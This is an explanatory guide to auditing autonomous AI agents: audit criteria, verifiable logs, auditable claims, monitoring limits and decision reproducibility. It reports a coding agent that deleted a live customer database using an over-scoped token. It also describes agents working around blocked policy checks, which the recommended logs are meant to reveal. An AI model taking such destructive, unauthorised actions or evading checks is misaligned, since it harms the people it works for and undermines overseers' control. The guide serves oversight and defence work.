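# How to audit autonomous AI systems and catch failures in their decisions

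## What an audit can and cannot do for an autonomous system

Auditing an autonomous AI system means checking, after it has acted, whether it acted as it should have. Accountants and safety inspectors worked this way long before anyone audited software. Audits matter for AI because companies now let AI systems act faster than any person could approve the actions, so people can't catch every mistake beforehand.

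A hypothetical security system guards a company's computer network. Every day, without asking anyone, it closes 3,000 alerts as harmless and cuts 30 machines off the network. One day it gets two of these decisions wrong. It isolates a healthy payroll server, and within minutes staff are phoning the IT desk and an engineer is reconnecting the machine. That afternoon it closes an alert about an odd login that was an intruder's, and nobody reports the mistake.

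Staff will report a wrongly isolated server whether or not there is an audit. A missed attack, which is a real attack that the system closed as harmless, stays hidden until someone looks for it or the intruder does something visible. Even if only one closure in 10,000 hides an attack, a company with about 90,000 closures a month misses about nine attacks a month. If it relies on an audit to find those nine after its earlier safeguards and live checks have missed them, it is using the audit as a backstop.

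### Criteria and evidence

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria fixed beforehand, ending in a stated conclusion. *Audit*, a glossary entry by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which also requires the process to be independent and the evaluation objective.

The criteria are the rules or standards the auditor uses to judge what happened, such as "no isolation of a listed server without approval". They must be set first, because an examiner who already knows that a decision went badly can nearly always think of a rule it should have followed. ERA's *Audit evidence*, quoting ISO's 2018 wording, defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. ISO has since published a revised version of the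 source standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Verifiability is the harder requirement to meet. If the security system stores the note "harmless" but discards the login data behind it, the auditor has a record of the closure but cannot check it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. In the paper's example, an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools) reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. A policy check may have blocked a first draft, after which the agent reworded it and a person approved the second attempt. Or the agent may have worked around the check. If the log holds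 only the database query and the sent email, the auditor cannot tell which happened, and the verdict on compliance should be "undecidable".

### Testing, approval, monitoring and audit

An audit is one of four stages at which people can catch a bad decision. The stages differ in what people can see and in what they can still do about the decision.

| Safeguard | What people can see | What they can still stop |
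|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Code, permissions, behaviour on chosen test cases | The release of a faulty version |
| Approval before an action | One proposed action and the reasons offered for it | That action |
| Live monitoring | The run so far, without its outcome | The rest of the run |
| Audit | The finished record, later consequences, patterns across many decisions | Harm still under way, and repetition |

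Approval is the safest of these for a few grave actions. For 3,000 closures a day, though, a person would have to judge more than two alerts a minute around the clock, and the system would no longer be autonomous. Software can do part of the approving. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each against a policy before it runs. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The team was testing its own program on a small set of attacks, so the result shows little more than feasibility. Even with better engineering, a check of this kind would stop only actions that break a rule. It would not have stopped the security system from closing the wrong alert on Tuesday, because the system has permission to close alerts.

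*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored automated auditors before, during and after agents' runs. Before a run, the auditors had to flag permissions that an agent did not need, across 1,187 configurations. Flagging every permission scored 0.601 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms with misses and reaches 1 for a perfect result. A language model acting as judge scored 0.695.

Methods for live warning were scored on how well they separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 660 runs from tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with users through tools, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the whole run available. On 376 runs of coding agents, a model that used only the size of the run reached 0.794 a quarter of the way through. But a real monitor would probably do worse, because failed runs in that collection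 tended to be shorter, and the quarter point was based on the run's final length, which nobody watching live would know.

Given the complete records of 126 failed runs, language models had to name the step that caused each failure. The best of the eleven models in the main comparison picked the right step 45 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for random choice. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent. The tasks differ too much from stage to stage to rank the stages by these scores, but the scores do show that an auditor who has the whole record and knows the run failed can still blame the wrong step about half the time.

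### Decisions, controls, organisation

Auditing a security system could mean three different jobs. The auditor can review individual decisions, checking whether the system was right to close each alert. The auditor can also examine the controls around the system, including which machines it may isolate, whether an isolation expires unless someone renews it, and who can edit the list of protected servers. Or the auditor can examine the organisation, checking whether anyone reads the findings and whether that person can switch the system off at two in the morning.

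A clean result in one of these is little evidence about the others. Two hundred correctly closed alerts are no evidence that the system cannot delete the backups, since it may never have had a reason to try. Nian and colleagues mention an existing scheme for language models that sorts audits into governance, model and application layers. They object that such frameworks do not address the issues that arise once a model takes actions, delegates tasks and deals with outside services. The objection is fair for an autonomous security system, because most of what can go wrong depends on what the model has access to.

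### When a backstop can work

An audit can serve as a backstop only if people can reverse the harm, or if the harm builds up slowly enough for a finding to arrive before the worst of it. Wrongful isolations meet this condition because an engineer can reconnect the machine. Missed attacks only sometimes do. A weekly audit has several chances to catch an intruder who spends six weeks moving quietly from machine to machine, but if an intruder encrypts every disk on the first night, the auditor can only explain the loss afterward.

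The failure must also leave evidence, preferably from a source other than the system's assessment of itself. And someone has to be able to act on the finding by reopening the alert, resetting the stolen password or removing the system's permission to close that type of alert. Companies probably neglect this last condition most, because a report looks the same whether or not anyone receives it.

If any of these is missing, auditing more decisions will not help. The company has to make the action slower or reversible, or prevent the system from taking it.

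### The database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found out how little time there can be to intervene. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to 24 April 2026. Leib (2026) reported it for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, with statements from the founders of PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted the database. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live customer database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the PocketOS founder said the disruption lasted 30 hours.

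*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's own explanation. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account, and it needed only one request to Railway's programming interface (API) to delete the data. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway restored the data from its off-site disaster backups within 30 minutes after its chief executive and the customer made contact, but nobody could have counted on this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked for any available backup, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

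Both companies had reputations to protect, and PocketOS stresses the missing confirmation step while Railway stresses the token's excessive permissions. But they agree on how the database was deleted, and if that account is right, no audit of the agent's decisions could have saved it. Nine seconds is too little time for even a person watching the screen to intervene.

An audit of the controls, by contrast, could have found the token's scope and the gap between website and API before the agent ran, without any insight into how the model reasons. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. These deletions can now be reversed during that window, so someone who reviews each day's deletions the next morning would be in time to undo a mistake.

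### What fieldwork found

Evidence on how people oversee agents in practice is thin. One recent source is *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. The laboratory team sets a task, runs the agent under fixed conditions, and then reviews the outputs and logs, without watching the agent work. Passi and Singh do not report in the main text how many people they observed or interviewed, and their cases come from this one team, so the study can show how oversight fails but not how often.

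In one reported example of after-the-fact auditing, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so the run passed. The team discovered only when it read through the procedure that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, and using another fly would have produced a wrong answer.

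The audit worked, but it took a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They argue that asking the agent for a summary doesn't solve the problem, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The same applies to the fluent confession ("I didn't verify") that the PocketOS agent produced when its user confronted it. The model generated that text afterwards, so the evidence is the token and the API request, not the confession.

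Anyone monitoring a system live faces the same flood of detail, under time pressure. The laboratory's lead researcher dealt with this by checking one well-chosen plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot do not rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong at an earlier step. It is a good check, but he also described an error it would miss. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them shifts every label by one video frame, yet the code still runs and the plot still looks right.

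Steering, their word for the instructions and limits that users set before a run, had a different problem. Sparse instructions left the agent to guess at the method, and in one small trial it did slightly worse with them. Full instructions cost more to run, and the team's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so success would prove little about the agent. Full instructions also require users to foresee the mistakes, which is much of the work they wanted to hand over.

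### The charge of false comfort

Passi and Singh themselves make much of the case against relying on audits. Detecting a failure after a run leaves little or no time to act on it, and small early errors compound while the agent keeps going. An organisation that has logs and a named supervisor can also feel protected. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this supervisor, who takes the blame for failures that he or she had no real means of preventing. The problem is worse with reliable systems, because people stop checking them. A critic could fairly conclude that the money should go into blocking bad actions before they happen.

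Nian and colleagues reply that an audit is still needed when a system can block actions, because someone has to explain the blocked actions, trace the allowed ones and establish who overrode what. That is true, but it is mostly an argument for keeping records. The fly case is the better reply. Someone asked to approve that result would have seen a tidy file with plausible numbers, and an automatic check against the tolerance did pass it. The fault was in the method, and people found it by going back afterwards and reading how the agent had reached the result.

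The critic is right about deletions and other actions that do irreversible damage in seconds. For those, the useful audit examines permissions and delays before an accident happens. But when a system wrongly closes an alert about an intruder's login, the login looks harmless to the system and quite possibly to a human approver too. The evidence of an intrusion may arrive days later, when the same account appears somewhere it shouldn't. A late check is often the only one with enough evidence to catch this kind of error, as long as it happens before the intruder has finished.

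## Writing rules that an audit can test

Companies usually have a criterion ready for the auditor, such as "the system is safe" or "a person approves every serious action", but the auditor cannot test either one as written.

The claim that a system is "safe" doesn't specify any behaviour. Someone could read all 90,000 closures and 900 isolations that the security system made in September and still not know which of them counted against the claim. "A person approves every serious action" is more specific, but it still leaves open which actions are serious, whether a click in a chat window is an approval, whether one approval can cover ten machines, and whether it can come five minutes late. Once something has gone wrong, the company can answer each of these questions in its own favour.

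### Four things to settle in advance

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets a minimum for a claim that an auditor can check. Before anyone reads a record, whoever makes the claim has to specify:

1. the policy, and which version of it;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
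4. the decision rule, which fixes what verdict follows from what evidence.

The version matters because companies edit their policies, and an auditor who judges an isolation from 3 September by a rule written on 20 September is using hindsight. It also matters who writes the record, because an auditor can't rely much on it if the party under audit could have written whatever it liked. If the decision rule is fixed early, nobody can learn whose approval was missing and then argue about whether that counts.

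Zhao's example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email.

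This claim covers less than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao defends batch approval, arguing that people who approve every action separately may come to trust the machine too readily, and that an auditor can still check a batch approval against what the agent sent. But a customer who hears that an audit supported "the approval claim" will probably assume that it covered all emails, so the firm should publish the exact claim next to the verdict.

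Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

Zhao uses three verdicts for claims that every action in scope met a policy. The auditor reports the claim as contradicted if the records prove that at least one of those actions broke the policy. Proving that something is missing, such as an approval, requires the record that should contain it to be complete for the relevant time. The auditor reports the claim as supported if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

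A claim that a system never does something is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose the claim is that the security system never isolates a critical server without approval, and its log for September contains eleven isolations of critical servers. An auditor can refute the claim by proving that one of them had no approval. Finding approvals for all eleven would not be enough to support it, because there could have been a twelfth that the system didn't log.

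Zhao proves this by imagining two histories of the same month. In the first, the log is complete and every isolation had approval. In the second, the system also isolated a server without approval and did not log it. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be false in the second history and "contradicted" would be false in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". To reach a different verdict, the auditor needs evidence that would differ if the extra isolation had happened.

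The proof assumes that the system may omit actions from its log but never invents them, and that other teams' records are accurate. The second assumption doesn't always hold, because network equipment also loses log entries.

A verdict on a "never" claim also doesn't show how often the rule was broken, since one unapproved isolation and two hundred both lead to "contradicted". Zhao leaves aside materiality, the accountant's term for whether an error is large enough to matter, so an auditor who uses these verdicts should also report the number of exceptions. For less important rules, the company could claim a rate instead. A claim that at least 99 per cent of its 900 isolations ended within a day allows nine exceptions, and a tenth would contradict it.

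### What accountants check before they accept a job

Zhao adapted the method from assurance work, in which a practitioner examines a statement so that other people can rely on it with more confidence. The international standard for such work outside financial audits is ISAE 3000. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), requires practitioners to be satisfied before accepting a job that the criteria are suitable and will be available to the report's users, and that they can expect to obtain the evidence they need. If these conditions aren't met and the client can't correct that, the practitioner must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

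Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the easiest to test, because it means that different practitioners should get reasonably consistent results when they use the criteria in similar circumstances. A company could give two engineers the same 30 isolations and ask which ones involved a critical server. If their answers differ, "critical" is too loosely defined to serve as a criterion. The standard's guidance also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "the system is safe" would not qualify.

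Accountants have some protection against claims that are too narrow. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the accountant can examine that part, but the report may have to state that it does not cover the rest. The accountant should also consider whether the client is leaving out parts that went worse. For example, a company might ask for an audit of its isolation approvals because it is proud of them or because it wants to keep auditors away from its closed alerts.

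Zhao takes another distinction, between *occurrence* and *completeness*, from *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on identifying where a company's accounts may be wrong. In the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants' *Singapore Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021), which is based on ISA 315, occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that all the events that should have been recorded were recorded.

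To test occurrence, an auditor picks an isolation in the system's log and looks for it in the network's records. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the network's records and looks for each isolation in the system's log. For actions, completeness is usually the bigger worry, because logging an isolation that never happened has little benefit. Approvals are different because an invented approval would hide a violation.

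### Rules that software can check

An auditor can check some rules just by comparing recorded fields. Nian and colleagues call these structural policies and give the example of a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Software can check such a rule against every action in a month if the log contains the right fields.

They prove that if a rule π cannot be decided without a certain field, and that field is missing from every recorded step that bears on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the record and ⊥ stands for "undecidable". Suppose the security system's log contains the name of the approving engineer but not the time of approval. However many isolations the system logs, the company cannot check whether approvals came before isolations, whether they were less than ten minutes old, or whether the engineer was on duty when giving them.

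The result is nearly a tautology, because it concerns fields that the rule needs by definition, but it is useful because the company can compare its rules with its log format before switching the system on. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of rules that a company can decide from its record. A company that can decide 14 of its 20 rules scores 0.7 and knows which six need another field.

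Other rules need judgement. The most important one for the security system is "Close an alert only if it is harmless", but no field in the log shows whether an alert was harmless. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem, giving the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. A company can substitute a rule that software can check, such as one that forbids the system from closing an alert about a login from a new country without saving the login data. But the system could follow this rule and still let an intruder in, so someone who knows about intrusions has to judge whether closing the alert was right.

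Companies risk auditing only what is easy to check. The security system could comply with a hundred structural rules and still miss nine attacks a month.

### The isolation claim, worked through

"The system never isolates a critical server without approval" sounds like a structural rule, but "critical" is a judgement. The company can remove it from the audit by keeping a list of protected servers. It also needs a definition of approval. In this example, approval means a grant, which is a permission that a separate program, the authorisation server, issues and records. The rewritten claim looks like this:

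| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Isolation policy, version 4: before the system isolates a server on the protected list, a signed-in duty engineer must approve a grant naming that server. A grant lasts ten minutes. |
| Actions and period | Every isolation by the system of a server that was on the list at the time, 1–30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | System log (the system); grant log (the authorisation server, run by the identity team); network log (the controller that carries out every isolation, run by the network team); dated copies of the list (IT operations) |
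| Decision rule | Contradicted by one proven isolation of a listed server with no valid grant in a complete grant log. Supported if the network log is complete and every isolation of a listed server by the system had a valid grant. Otherwise undecidable. |
| Out of reach | What the engineer understood when approving; whether the right servers are on the list |

On 4 September the system isolated the payroll server. Its log records the isolation at 14:02:15 under grant 118. The grant log shows that the duty engineer approved grant 118 for the payroll server 25 seconds earlier, and the network log shows the server going offline a second after the system's entry. The three records were written separately and match, so this isolation met the policy. It may still have been a mistake, because an engineer can approve the isolation of a healthy machine.

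Five days later the system isolated the mail server. Its log contains no grant, but it does contain the note "confirmed by duty engineer", taken from the system's own chat window. The network log confirms the isolation, and the grant log, which is complete for that day, has no grant for the mail server. The isolation therefore broke the policy and contradicts the claim for the whole of September.

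The engineer may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it. The auditor found only that this isolation lacked the valid grant that the company's policy requires. If the policy had accepted confirmations in the chat window, the auditor could not have called the isolation a violation. But the auditor could not have verified the approval either, because the only evidence of it would be a note written by the system under audit.

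The system isolated the backup server on 17 September. The system log contains no reference to a grant, and the identity team lost that hour of the grant log while moving it to new storage. The verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation, because the engineer may have approved a grant whose record was lost.

This seems to reward losing logs, so Zhao has the auditor report the loss as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. A company can also adopt a rule that it must be able to produce the grant for every such isolation for a year. Losing the log then breaks that rule, whatever the engineer did.

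The auditor counts twelve isolations of listed servers in the network log and eleven in the system log. The extra one came from the system's account and has no grant. The system may have acted without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or an engineer may have used the same account for a script. Until another record shows which program sent the command, the auditor can't tell whether the claim covers this isolation.

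The auditor has matched nine of the twelve isolations to valid grants. The September verdict is still "contradicted" because of the mail server. Without the mail server, the verdict would be "undecidable" because of the other two unmatched isolations.

These cases follow an email example that Zhao made up for teaching, without running an agent. Zhao has not tested the method but suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some fields and records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

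### When the rule itself is unlawful

Every verdict so far has depended on the policy being sound. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of assuming that it is. From 2015, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income from tax data evenly across the year's fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those thirteen fortnights. The software averages her income over the whole year, which comes to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the department concludes that she was overpaid and sends her a debt notice. An auditor who checked only whether the software had averaged her income correctly would find no error.

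*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who examines complaints against government agencies. His office examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*). That qualification matters because the department had stopped asking employers for information and left individuals to supply it.

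The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) lists the problems Glenn found: poor usability and transparency, and faults that better planning and testing could have reduced. The office made eight recommendations and found significant progress on them in April 2019 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). But a department can make its debt notices clearer and its website easier to use even if it has no legal right to the money.

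Late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department had by then wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law's income provisions.

Evidence against the rule had been available for years, though not in the software's logs. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions that struck down the use of averaging while the scheme was running. An auditor who asked for those decisions and the department's legal advice would have had good reason to doubt the rule. Honest answers might have been hard to get. In her preface, reproduced in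 Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

An audit therefore has to test the criteria as well as the actions, and assurance practice already provides for this. A practitioner who finds during an ISAE 3000 engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they continue. The ISCA standard also notes that managers of public bodies often assert that their transactions complied with the law, and that a financial audit may cover this assertion. Showing that every debt followed the business rules would not have shown that every debt was lawful. Only evidence from outside the system could have settled that.

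Auditors who are allowed to question the criteria could do so with hindsight, which fixing the criteria beforehand was meant to prevent. They can avoid this by testing the criteria before reading any records. The test compares the criteria with something that has more authority than the policy, such as a law, a contract or the purpose the company gave for the rule, and its result is reported separately.

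For the isolation claim, that means asking which servers would stop the business if they went offline, and comparing the answer with the protected list. If the list omits the server that runs the building's door locks, the system can isolate that server every day without approval, and the auditor can still find the claim fully supported.

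## The records an auditor needs

On 8 September the security system received an alert that someone had logged in to an accountant's account from Portugal, where she had never logged in before. The system found a trip to Lisbon in her calendar that seemed to explain the login, and closed the alert 23 seconds after it arrived. The accountant had cancelled the trip but did not delete it from her calendar until 10 September. Four days later, at three in the morning, someone used her account to open the backup server.

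If the log holds only "alert 20417, harmless, user travelling", an auditor who reads it at the end of the month will check the calendar, find no trip, and conclude that the system invented one. The company may then spend weeks looking for a fault in the model, when the mistake was treating an out-of-date calendar as proof.

### One closure, step by step

The middle column of this table is a short sample record of the closure. The right-hand column gives the question an auditor can't answer if that part of the record is missing.

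| What to record | Sample entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and data seen | Alert 20417, 15:12:08, with a copy of the login record (account, address, device) | Was the closure reasonable on what the system knew then? |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model version, prompt 12 | Did a change to the system cause a run of bad closures? |
| Tool and policy versions | Calendar tool 2.3, closure policy 7 | Which rules applied that day? |
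| Tool calls, with arguments and answers | Calendar search for this user, 7–9 September; answer "Lisbon" | Did the stated grounds exist? |
| Authority | Service account with permission to close login alerts of medium severity or lower, granted by the head of security | Could the system close this alert, and who allowed it to? |
| Blocked and retried attempts | Mailbox search, blocked by rule 4; calendar search followed | Did the system accept a refusal or work around it? |
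| Approvals and overrides | None required under policy 7; no override | Did a person share in the decision? |
| Written reasoning | "User is travelling" | What grounds did the system give? |
| Result | Closed as harmless, 15:12:31, confirmed by the ticket system | Did the action take effect? |
| Later findings | 14 September: account used on backup server, analyst reopened the alert | Was the decision right, and how long did the mistake last? |

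The record needs copies of anything that can change, because a link to the calendar would show the auditor only its current contents. The model can also change, since cloud providers may put a new version behind the same model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. A company that rents its model should store any version identifier returned with each answer, such as OpenAI's "system fingerprint".

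The blocked mailbox search is useful to the auditor even though it produced nothing, because it shows that the system looked for better evidence than the calendar and couldn't get it.

The log needs an approval entry even when no approval was required, because an auditor can't tell from a blank field whether approval was unnecessary or someone failed to record it. Nian and colleagues admit a similar weakness in their measure of how much of a run the log covers, and suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

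Authority is harder to record, because it can change during a run and one agent can pass work to another. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part under a shared identifier.

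Later findings should go in as new, dated entries. If the analyst had changed "harmless" to "attack" in the original record, nobody could see what the system had decided on the day or work out the detection lag, which was six days here.

Collecting all this is still difficult, even for software built to do it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental recorder with fifteen types of record, including tool calls, network calls, policy events and human approvals. In ten test scenarios it recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. But its records were only 65 per cent complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have left, because it doesn't yet capture some categories of event. These results come from a developer testing his own system, but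 he had little reason to understate its completeness.

### Decisions not to act

Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so the record of the closure may be the only evidence about the decision. It should therefore be at least as detailed as the record of an isolation.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires more detail about tool calls than about decisions, which is the wrong way round. Every entry has some common fields, such as the time and the agent's version. An entry for a tool call must also contain the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. An entry for a decision only has to add the type of decision, such as "reject" or "classify". The policy behind the decision, the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered are all optional. A security system could meet this format with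 3,000 entries a day that amount to "classify, success", where "success" means that the system closed the alert, whether or not there was an intruder.

Some decisions not to act don't look like decisions. The system may request the login history and carry on without it when the request times out. Or it may write a filter that suppresses 200 similar alerts before they open. The log has to include the failed request, the filter and each suppressed alert. Otherwise an auditor who examines closed alerts will miss the suppressed ones, because they never opened.

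Records of cases in which nothing seemed to happen will take up 99 per cent of the storage, but they are needed because they include all the missed attacks.

### Measuring whether the records are good enough

A company could compare its log with the table above section by section and still not know how much is missing overall. To measure this, Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each with two measures.

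| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; number of steps, or length of time, in the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation to the point where the record reveals it |
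| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from none to signed entries; time needed to verify it |

The pairs are necessary because a log can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that on one day the security system's log contains all 30 isolations but only 2,940 of the 3,000 closures:

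action coverage = 2,970 ÷ 3,030 ≈ 0.98

Suppose also that reconstructing a decision takes ten fields, and that the log has all ten for isolations but only four for closures. The second measure, record fidelity, averages the share of necessary fields over the recorded actions:

record fidelity = (30 × 1.0 + 2,940 × 0.4) ÷ 2,970 ≈ 0.41

A manager who saw only the first number would think the records were nearly perfect. Lifecycle coverage has the same problem. A log that covers 90 per cent of a run's phases may lack one step or a thousand, depending on how long the missing phase was.

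Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of these measures reach thresholds the company sets. They leave out the other three (the two times and the chain length), which describe how slow or laborious an audit will be. The other measures depend on integrity, because even complete fields are of little use if someone could have edited them. Among the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed, integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected, and only two approaches protected records against unnoticed changes.

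The framework has practical gaps. Its first measure divides by the number of relevant actions that happened, and an auditor can't get that number from the system's own log. The averages also don't distinguish a lost record of a printer fault from a lost record of an intruder's login. Nian and colleagues don't say how high the thresholds should be, and they haven't used the method for a complete audit of any deployed system. For now the measures are probably most useful before deployment, when an engineer can still add the six missing fields.

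### Records from before the decision

The closure record includes the prompt's version number, 12, but not the company's reason for using that version. That reason belongs in the records of how people built, tested and changed the system.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that companies keep these records as one chronological trail. The trail would cover the original model's training, selection, adaptation, testing and deployment, followed by monitoring and incident response. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that later turns out to be unsuitable. The bank has to find out which model version and prompt template were in use when the chatbot made the recommendation, who approved the release, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many companies, this information is scattered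 across emails, configuration files and test software.

Their most useful proposal is to record human decisions as events in the same trail. An approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement that a test is complete gets an entry with its owner, reason, scope and any conditions. Suppose an engineer introduced prompt 12 on 1 September with a new instruction to accept calendar entries as evidence of travel, and the head of security waived the usual test on login alerts until the end of the month. With these two entries, the auditor can trace one bad closure to a decision that may have affected hundreds.

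Nian and colleagues object that this trail, like the layered audit schemes, leaves out what an agent does during a run. The two approaches can be combined if both use the same version numbers, which would let an auditor trace a closure to the approval of the prompt behind it. Ojewale and colleagues have written a small software library to show that such a trail is feasible, but they leave the question of how auditors would use one to future research.

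They also warn that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. Prompt 12 came a week before the bad closure, but the system might have closed the alert under prompt 11 too.

### Running the decision again

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed, so giving the system the same alert with prompt 11 may not be a reliable test.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at zero the model takes the most probable token. Even at zero, the same input can produce different answers, because a commercial server processes many customers' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups its additions. Computers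 round intermediate results, so a different grouping can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. A system's decision could therefore depend on how busy the provider's other customers were at the time.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They all shared the same first 102 tokens. When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers matched.

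Exact repetition is therefore possible, but it reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a loss of about 61.5 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's baseline version. It also describes a newer method that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. This method would suit the 30 isolations, but the company doesn't know in advance which of the 3,000 closures it will want to repeat.

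Borderline decisions may be the hardest to repeat. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models and types of hardware. The variation between runs was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The experiments measured tokens, not whole decisions, but the choice between "close" and "escalate" is probably less repeatable for a borderline alert than for an obvious false alarm.

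*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a company has to record to reproduce a model's text exactly: the revisions of the model and of its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the software that runs the model, the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the batch policy. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't find out most of this. For ordinary evaluation, the paper recommends comparing outcomes instead of text, and auditors usually care about the outcome.

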